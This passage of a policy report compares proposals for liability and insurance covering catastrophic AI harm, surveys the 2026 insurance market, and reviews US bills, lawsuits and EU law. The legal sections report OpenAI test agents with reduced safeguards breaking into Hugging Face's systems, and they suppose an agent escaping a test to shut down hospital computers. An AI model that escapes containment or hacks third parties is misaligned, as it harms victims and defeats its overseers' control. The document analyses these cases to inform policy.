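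Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke the licence of a body that had neglected its work, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. But the commission might hesitate to remove protection from half the industry because of one company's accident.

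If both accidents in the example resulted from misuse, a certified developer that had not been grossly negligent would expect to pay nothing, and safety would depend on the standards and audits. The private bodies could lose their licences after a disaster, but unlike insurers they would not have to pay for it. Ball suggests that a legislature could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. For larger incidents, the developer might have no protection, or the law might presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

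### The designs compared

| Design | Who pays | For which harm | Up to what sum | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | The developer, and others in the supply chain whose activity was abnormally dangerous | The accident itself, plus the uninsurable risk it reveals | No fixed cap, but courts limit punitive awards and companies can run out of money | Smaller accidents are likely to come first, and juries can estimate the larger risk |
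| Hanson | The system's owner and its insurer | Accidents that resemble runaway AI | Whatever the formula gives | Runaway AI has near misses, and the eight conditions measure how near |
| Trout | The developer alone, through compulsory insurance | Events that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses | A cap, perhaps around $200 billion | Insurers can cover the risk, and a higher cap would add little care |
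| Friedman | The responsible developer, then its rivals | Catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible developer can pay | The combined wealth of the industry | Rivals can see and influence one another's safety |
| Ball | Nobody in the AI industry for most misuse by users of certified models, and the developer for other harm | Ordinary liability, minus the protected misuse | Ordinary limits | Private bodies set good standards and enforce them |

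A legislature could combine some of these proposals. Friedman designed his rule to work with any other liability law or insurance requirement, so it could extend Trout's fund beyond what one developer's insurer would pay. Combining Friedman's rule with Weil's punitive damages would be harder to justify, because rivals could owe $80 billion after an accident that did only $1 billion of harm. Ball's protection would conflict with Weil's rule unless the protection ended when misuse revealed a risk of catastrophe.

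## Who could insure catastrophic AI harm?

Weil, Hanson and Trout would all require AI developers to carry insurance, but insurers sell very little of this coverage. The largest policies written specifically for AI in 2026 covered about $50 million. Trout suggests capping liability at around $200 billion, which is 4,000 times as much.

### The market in late 2026

Most insurance that might pay for AI losses doesn't mention AI. If a hotel's chatbot defames a guest, the hotel may have only an ordinary liability policy that neither grants nor excludes cover for what software writes. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers bear falls under silent cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

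Insurers have not charged for this risk, and many now want to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, which includes defamation. A second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third excludes injury and damage caused by a firm's products or finished work.

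By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, so the number doesn't show how many customers have lost coverage. AIG and Chubb, for example, could use Verisk's exclusions but had not necessarily done so.

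Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites an exclusion that the insurer W.R. Berkley proposed for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover even if the plaintiff was wrong to blame AI for the accident.

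Brokers, who negotiate for customers, have resisted AI exclusions. The head of Marsh's brokerage business wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and cause more disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, and Cowbell will offer smaller American firms a policy for mistakes by AI agents from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain, which could include almost any large language model.

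Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They sorted the threats into those that policies explicitly cover, those that policies don't mention but might cover, those that policies exclude, and those that private insurers normally can't cover.

The large developers need far more cover than any of these policies provides. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that these developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. His company would benefit from that demand, but the known sums also suggest a large gap.

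| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest limits on specialist AI policies | $25 million to $50 million |
| OpenAI's total cover, as Allen reports it | About $300 million |
| Limit beyond which Trout expects insurers to refuse | About $500 million |
| Copyright settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds | $1.5 billion |

Trout talked with insurers for his 2025 paper and estimated that a developer could buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. For $300 million of cover, that would be $18 million to $30 million a year. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

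### How one model can cause thousands of claims

Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of coverage to each of 10,000 firms that use AI, and each firm has a 1 in 100 chance of a full claim in any year. If the firms' failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay close to $100 million every year. If claims come only from a flaw in a model that all the firms use, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but about once in a hundred years it will owe $10 billion. It then needs about a hundred times as much capital, like the insurer of 100 plants that fail together.

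An insurer that covers many industries could still face claims from all of them at once if an AI model fails. A bank, a hospital and an airline rarely suffer the same fire, but they may all rely on the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reported that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. An update that made one of those models give confident but wrong answers about drug doses could injure patients in hundreds of hospitals before anyone withdrew it.

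For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. To enforce this, a claims adjuster would have to work out whether the model or the customer's software was responsible, for example by running the same request on the model alone. The adjuster could do this only if the customer had kept detailed records. The exclusion would leave customers without cover for the failures most likely to affect all of them at once. They might recover little from the developer because, as Allen notes, AI companies limit their liability to business customers by contract.

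### A mutual insurer for AI developers

A single policy for the developer would be easier to limit than thousands of policies for its customers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) proposed that the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, insure one another through a mutual. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI risks, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also recommends a mutual. Its 37 authors include those three as well as employees of QBE, Generali, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them necessarily endorse every proposal.

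A mutual could work as follows.

1. Each developer pays a premium, and the mutual sets safety standards that members must meet to stay insured.
2. Engineers on loan from the developers help the mutual judge how risky each company's systems are.
3. After an accident or a near miss, other members review what went wrong.
4. The mutual pays claims, spends some of its money on safety research that all members can use, and returns any surplus to them.

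The clearest advantage of sharing the cost of accidents is that all the members have a reason to pay for safety research. Otherwise, a company that discovers a better way to control its models pays for all the research itself, while its rivals get much of the benefit.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites as a precedent the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick. That mutual could learn from its claims because Philadelphia had many houses and frequent fires, whereas an AI mutual might have five members and no past catastrophe. If each member paid $200 million a year, the mutual would need ten years without a claim to save $10 billion. Its members' models might also share the same flaw, which could lead to several claims at once.

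The nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a closer match in size and technical difficulty. But it covers the utilities' own plants, while an AI mutual would mostly have to cover outsiders' losses, which may be much harder to measure than the cost of repairing a reactor.

Developers may prefer to carry the risk themselves rather than set up a mutual. In a 2025 paper, Trout proposes requiring the few frontier AI developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for catastrophes, without the usual exclusions for biological weapons or power grid failures. He would not accept cover from a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because no outsider would then check the developer's risk. If the developers still did not form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies share the business through a joint underwriting association. Trout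 expects this to cost developers more than a mutual would, so the threat of it might persuade them to form one.

Friedman's shared liability could give developers another incentive to insure. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers who had to pay for one another's disasters might arrange mutual insurance.

### Adding more layers of cover

Even $2 billion would cover little of the damage from a disaster. Trout and colleagues therefore propose a tower, in which each source of money pays only after the one below it has run out. They combine private insurance, a mutual, catastrophe bonds and the government, along with shared liability like Friedman's. They don't propose amounts, so the table uses invented ones to show how a tower might pay for a $60 billion accident.

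| Layer | Part of the loss it covers | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own money | First $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The mutual | $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Reinsurers and catastrophe bonds | $10 billion to $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Government | Above $20 billion | $40 billion |

The developer pays first so that it still has a reason to prevent smaller accidents. The mutual has $9 billion at stake, enough to justify employing its own engineers. Reinsurers lose money only in accidents that cost more than $10 billion, but they can refuse to cover a mutual with lax standards.

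Trout and colleagues think private insurers could survive a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They also think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if they shared incident data, agreed on standards and tested customers' systems. Such cover would have to grow from $50 million to billions in four years, and competitors would have to share information that each might prefer to keep private.

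They are less hopeful about catastrophe bonds, which supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argued that bonds could fill the gap left by insurers and force developers to adopt tougher safety standards. But investors know much less about the risk than developers do, so somebody would still have to inspect the models and estimate the risk before investors could sensibly buy the bonds.

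*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) describes a different three-layer design. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the largest losses. Unlike the mutual in the table, the pool would have regular claims to learn from. But developers would have less reason to monitor one another's catastrophic risks, since the government would pay for those losses.

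### Fees based on experts' estimates

None of these layers could pay for human extinction or a collapse of government. For such harms, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed charging developers in advance. Trout wrote this paper as an independent researcher and finished the research for his 2025 paper before joining AIUC, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

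Under the 2024 proposal, a developer would pay the government a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size. Officials would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a yearly survey. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the experts put its chance at 1 in 100,000 per training run, the fee would be $10 million. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $1 billion.

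Experts may not bother to think carefully, and developers have a reason to give low estimates. Trout would base respondents' pay on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 experts say whether an AI model has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Forty say yes, and on average they predict that 40% of the group will say yes. The sixty who say no predict on average that 15% will say yes.

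| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Actual share divided by prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | Bonus |
| No | 75% | 60% | 0.8 | Penalty |

In a simplified version of the method, the score is the logarithm of the ratio, about +0.47 for yes and −0.22 for no. The full version also rewards accurate predictions.

Voting with the expected majority would have lost money here. The method works because people usually treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes expects 40% of the group to agree, but expects the doubters to predict a lower figure. She therefore expects yes answers to be more common than the group predicts on average, and the same reasoning leads a doubter to answer no. Each person gets the best expected score by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

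A developer could save far more on its fee by lying than it would earn from the survey, and several developers could agree to lie together. Trout suggests surveying mostly independent experts, ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, fining collusion and rewarding whistleblowers. But a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees may exaggerate their risks.

The method gives experts a reason to report what they believe, but those beliefs can still be wrong because the experts lack relevant experience. The AI specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament presumably gave honest answers, yet the two groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of about eight.

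The survey's questions also determine what the fee rewards. Trout's example question is about the risk from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the questions distinguished models only by computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount. Trout criticised the government's old nuclear indemnity fees for the same problem, since they depended on a plant's power output and owners saved nothing by running their plants more safely.

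Some of the money would go back into safety research through quadratic financing, which directs public money to projects that several companies consider useful. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the formula would raise its total to $16 million, while a project that received $4 million from one developer would get no addition. Developers could cheat by agreeing to fund one another's projects.

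### When do insurers make their clients safer?

An insurer can inspect a client, raise its premium or refuse to cover it. But insurance also gives the client less to lose from an accident, so it may raise or lower the accident rate. Trout (2025) reviewed earlier research to find out when insurers do more good than harm.

| | More likely to reduce harm | Less likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | A few large companies | Many consumers or small firms |
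| Policy limit | More than about $100 million | Small enough to wait for claims data |
| Liability | Strict and clear | Dependent on proof of carelessness |
| Insurer | A mutual or a specialist | A general insurer |
| Competition | One insurer, which keeps the benefit of its safety work | Many insurers, which can take over a client that another has made safer |
| Source of harm | Accidents in a familiar technology | Crime, fast-changing technology or illness that appears decades later |

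Pollution insurance fits the pattern. The studies Trout cited suggest that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground tanks, tended to reduce harm. Frontier AI would meet several of the conditions if a few developers bought large policies from one mutual. But a mutual can't do much about how quickly the technology changes or about criminals misusing it.

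The details of an insurance law would therefore matter. If a law made every AI business buy $100 million of general cover, insurers could exclude catastrophes and learn from small claims as they came in. The largest developers would probably use captives. Trout expects such a law to do little for safety.

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff made the sceptical case in 2025, using cyber insurance as evidence. According to Trout, they found that cyber insurers struggled to judge individual companies' risk and often limited their losses by hiring lawyers. After a data breach, the insurer typically sends a lawyer, who brings in the technical investigators. If the investigators find that the company ignored a warning, victims could use their report to prove negligence, so the lawyer has a reason to keep it secret. Secrecy may save the insurer money, but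 it prevents other companies from learning from the mistake.

Allen considers cyber insurance a success. He argues that insurers' requirements determined what companies did about security, while Congress passed only narrow laws. Allen could be right even if insurers hide the causes of breaches, because they can do that and still make clients adopt basic precautions. The spread of those precautions also doesn't show whether breaches became rarer.

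Trout proposes strict liability, which gives companies less reason to hide evidence of carelessness. Weil's punitive damages would give them some reason to hide evidence again. A report showing that a small accident nearly became a catastrophe could cost the developer billions, so its lawyers would want to suppress it.

Insurance for executives could have a similar effect. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover directors and officers after a safety problem had been reported inside their company. Executives would have more reason to fix known problems, but they might also discourage employees from reporting problems.

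### The moral hazard of a public backstop

Allen worries mainly that businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it. His proposals include a federal system for approving AI products, modeled on the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology. He would also have the government coordinate data on AI incidents and share the cost of catastrophic AI losses, as it does for terrorism.

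The approval system could give insurers a standard for judging customers. But Trout and colleagues warn against giving companies blanket immunity in return for a certificate, because a company that can't be sued has little reason to do more than the certificate requires.

Better data would help insurers whether or not the government shared their losses. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes adapting the terrorism programme's yearly data call, which combines underwriting with a kind of war game. For example, officials might ask every insurer what it would owe if a leading AI model failed for a day. To answer, insurers would have to find out which of their customers used the model.

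Trout and colleagues support a public backstop because they fear that insurers would withdraw AI cover after a disaster, as they did with terrorism cover in 2001. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on comparisons with modeled cyber disasters. They also argue that the government would have to help after a disaster anyway, and that promising the money in advance would allow it to demand premiums and safety measures.

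A government backstop can make a disaster more likely. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, and the government pays for everything above $20 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, of which the developer and its insurers bear $2 million. A precaution that costs $3 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 million a year but save the developer and its insurers only $1 million, so they would skip it.

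Charging the developer a flat $8 million a year for the government's share would protect taxpayers on average but would not change the developer's decision about the precaution. To do that, the fee would have to fall to $4 million if the developer took the precaution. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from funds that charge everyone the same rate, such as the oil spill fund. The American terrorism scheme charges insurers nothing in advance, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. A government that copied it for AI would take on the largest losses without giving developers any financial reason to make them less likely.

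## What does the law now say about catastrophic AI harm?

How much liability insurance helps victims depends on what they can claim in court. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on liability for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anyone hurt by an agent has to rely on older laws about carelessness, defective products and hacking.

### What an injured stranger could claim in the United States

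Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Her family never agreed to the developer's terms of service, so those terms can't limit their claim. They would most likely sue the developer for negligence, and would have to prove that its carelessness in training, testing or containing the agent caused the death.

Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, explained that this is hard because nobody has established what reasonable care means for the most capable models, and the developer holds most of the evidence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior pointed out that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. But there is no rule for containing an AI agent that is as familiar as stopping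 at a red light.

The family could also claim that the agent was a defective product. Courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's briefing *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Product liability generally applies to things a company sells or distributes, so it may not cover a model that only the developer's own staff have used.

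Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would not require the family to prove carelessness or a defect. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to apply it to AI developers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

If a human employee had attacked the hospital to complete an assigned task, the employer would be liable even if it had hired and trained him carefully. An AI agent is not legally an employee. Dickinson Wright argues that this helps victims, because a company can't blame its own tool. But that doesn't necessarily make the company liable when it has been careful. A driver, for example, usually pays for a crash only if he drove carelessly. Weil noted that treating agents like employees would still leave a gap. A company would be liable for an agent that broke the law while doing its assigned job, but probably not for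 one that pursued a goal of its own, which is what most worries people who fear a loss of control.

The hospital might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000. The act covers intentional access, and a developer may not have known what its agent was doing. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggested that a company that disabled safeguards could be liable under the act's recklessness clause. But that clause covers reckless damage only when it follows an intentional break-in, which the hospital would still have to prove. The act also rules out civil claims for negligently designed software.

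Businesses that lose only money may have no negligence claim. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak did not injure anyone at those businesses or damage their property. An AI agent that closed a bank for a week could leave thousands of firms in the same position.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an unusually easy case for a victim to bring, because OpenAI admitted the agents were its own and that it had reduced their safeguards for the test, and it had enough money to pay damages. Hugging Face would still have had to prove negligence. Weil doubted that reducing the safeguards was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the value of testing a less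 restricted model. But a court could accept that decision and still find that OpenAI had been careless in containing the agents.

OpenAI could argue that nobody had seen such an escape before. Calo told AFP that later defendants would lose that argument, because it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove foreseeability once such incidents had begun (The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*).

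Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not sue OpenAI for the time being. He said that with about 200 employees, it had neither the resources nor the desire for a long fight with the largest AI developers (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). Instead, he asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build security tools (Jacobs, 2026, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). In Shavell's model, a low chance of a lawsuit weakens the incentive to take care, and here the chance was low even though the victim knew whom to sue.

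On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued instead, asking a California court to bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI's agents had not broken into LASST's computers, but the group said it had diverted work and resources to respond to the incident (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions but not damages, so a victory could change how OpenAI tests its models without compensating anyone.

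LASST's complaint against OpenAI relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, under which a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reproduces the wording. The law does not make the company strictly liable. LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's hacking law. That law covers only knowing access, so LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew what the agents were doing or deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

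Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. He wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, which suggests that more cases may follow.

### The competing bills

Legislators and lobbyists have proposed very different rules for the next case.

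| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of frontier models | Intent or recklessness, if the developer has published safety and transparency plans | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage | Faced a Senate deadline in May 2026 and is not known to have passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers of AI agents | Recklessness for operators, and lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Hacking damage, with no mass-harm threshold reported | Announced on 1 October 2026 and still a proposal in mid-November |
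| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Mainly developers | Would make it easier for third parties to sue | None reported | Draft released on 7 October 2026 and still a proposal in mid-November |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers only | Strict liability | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | A template published in July 2026 |
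| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Nobody, because it regulates developers and does not set damages | None for damages | An imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | An early draft that Anthropic was circulating in October 2026 |

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* described SB 3444 while the state senate was considering it. OpenAI supported the bill, but Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Under the bill, a developer that had published its plans and was careless but not reckless could owe the full amount under ordinary negligence law if its model did $900 million of property damage, but would owe nothing if the damage were $1.1 billion. The developer would lose much of its financial reason to prevent rare, catastrophic accidents.

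In July the governor signed a different bill (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law, SB 315, requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a bill with similar thresholds but the opposite effect, because above them victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill covers general-purpose models that could cause catastrophic harm and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could collect the whole award from any of them. The developer of an open-weight model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after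 releasing it. Businesses that merely use the model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to make them pay.

The institute's summary does not mention compulsory insurance, so a developer could still be unable to pay the damages it owed. An accident that killed 20 people would also fall below the threshold, even if it revealed a much larger danger. Weil would make the developer in such a case pay damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

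The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat), would cover only hacking. MeriTalk reported that it would extend the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in July, so the dispute under this bill would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would not help the victims of a biological weapon that a terrorist designed with an AI model.

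Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described both this bill and the Hawley-Murphy bill as ways to hold operators and developers liable for hacking.

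The $1 billion figure in Anthropic's draft determines when the government may try to block a model, and is not a liability cap. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explained that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The threshold would not reduce what a developer owed if its model did $10 billion of damage, or prevent victims from suing if it did $10 million.

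The bills would treat the hospital example very differently. Suppose the attack killed 150 patients and the developer had been careless but not reckless.

- Under current law, the families could recover damages if they proved negligence.
- Under SB 3444, they would recover nothing from a developer that had published its plans.
- Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the developer would be liable if it should have known that the agent could hack and had not taken reasonable safeguards.
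- Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the families would only have to prove that the model caused the deaths.
- Anthropic's draft would leave their claims to other laws, but the government might have been able to block the model beforehand.

### Why developers want uniform rules

OpenAI told CBS News that it supported state bills such as SB 3444 as steps towards a consistent safety framework, which it hoped would shape national law. Without such a framework, a company that releases one model across the country would have to follow different rules on testing, audits and incident reports in each state. Its liability is also hard to predict. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

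These are good arguments for a single rule, but they don't show that the rule should be lenient. Strict liability in every state would be just as uniform as a liability shield. Anthropic's draft is less favorable to developers than SB 3444 was. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but would not excuse developers from paying for harm.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft law "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill (AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model by emergency order. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing new duties in several areas. Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November to let states keep stricter laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.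 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

### The Trump administration's position

The administration says it prefers liability under existing law to new safety rules. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to make AI companies liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. He also said the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach (Pringle 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*).

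On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It did not say what would happen to those that refused. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubted existing cybersecurity and product liability laws were strong enough for this approach. If courts apply negligence, as Calo expects, the administration's policy leaves them to decide after each accident what developers should have done.

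Bessent gave the example of a laboratory that warns of a 10% chance of extinction and then asks for protection from liability. He had good reason to refuse, but liability is mainly useful against smaller disasters. In those cases, the outcome of a claim depends on questions about fault that courts have not yet answered.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They are preparing bills that include liability for AI companies (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026, relaying a Reuters report). As of 4 December, there was no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state rules (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Federal bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets will expire, and their sponsors would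 have to reintroduce them. President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence over harm from AI. If a victim proved that a company had broken certain safety duties, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on each country's own law.

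The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

| | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Software, including AI systems | Free and open-source software supplied outside a business activity |
| Claimants | Individuals | Companies |
| Harm to people | Death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination and breaches of privacy |
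| Harm to property | Private property and data | Property used only for work, data used for work, and purely financial losses |

Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume a defect. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

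The directive also drops a provision that let countries cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect. It does not require producers to carry insurance.

A producer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may limit this defence. For AI, this defence could protect developers from liability for the failures they understand least.

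If the hospital attack happened in Europe and the agent was a defective product on the EU market, the patient's family could sue under the directive. A company in Hugging Face's position could not, because only individuals can claim under it. The directive also would not clearly apply to an unreleased model that escaped from a test, since the developer would not have put it on the market.
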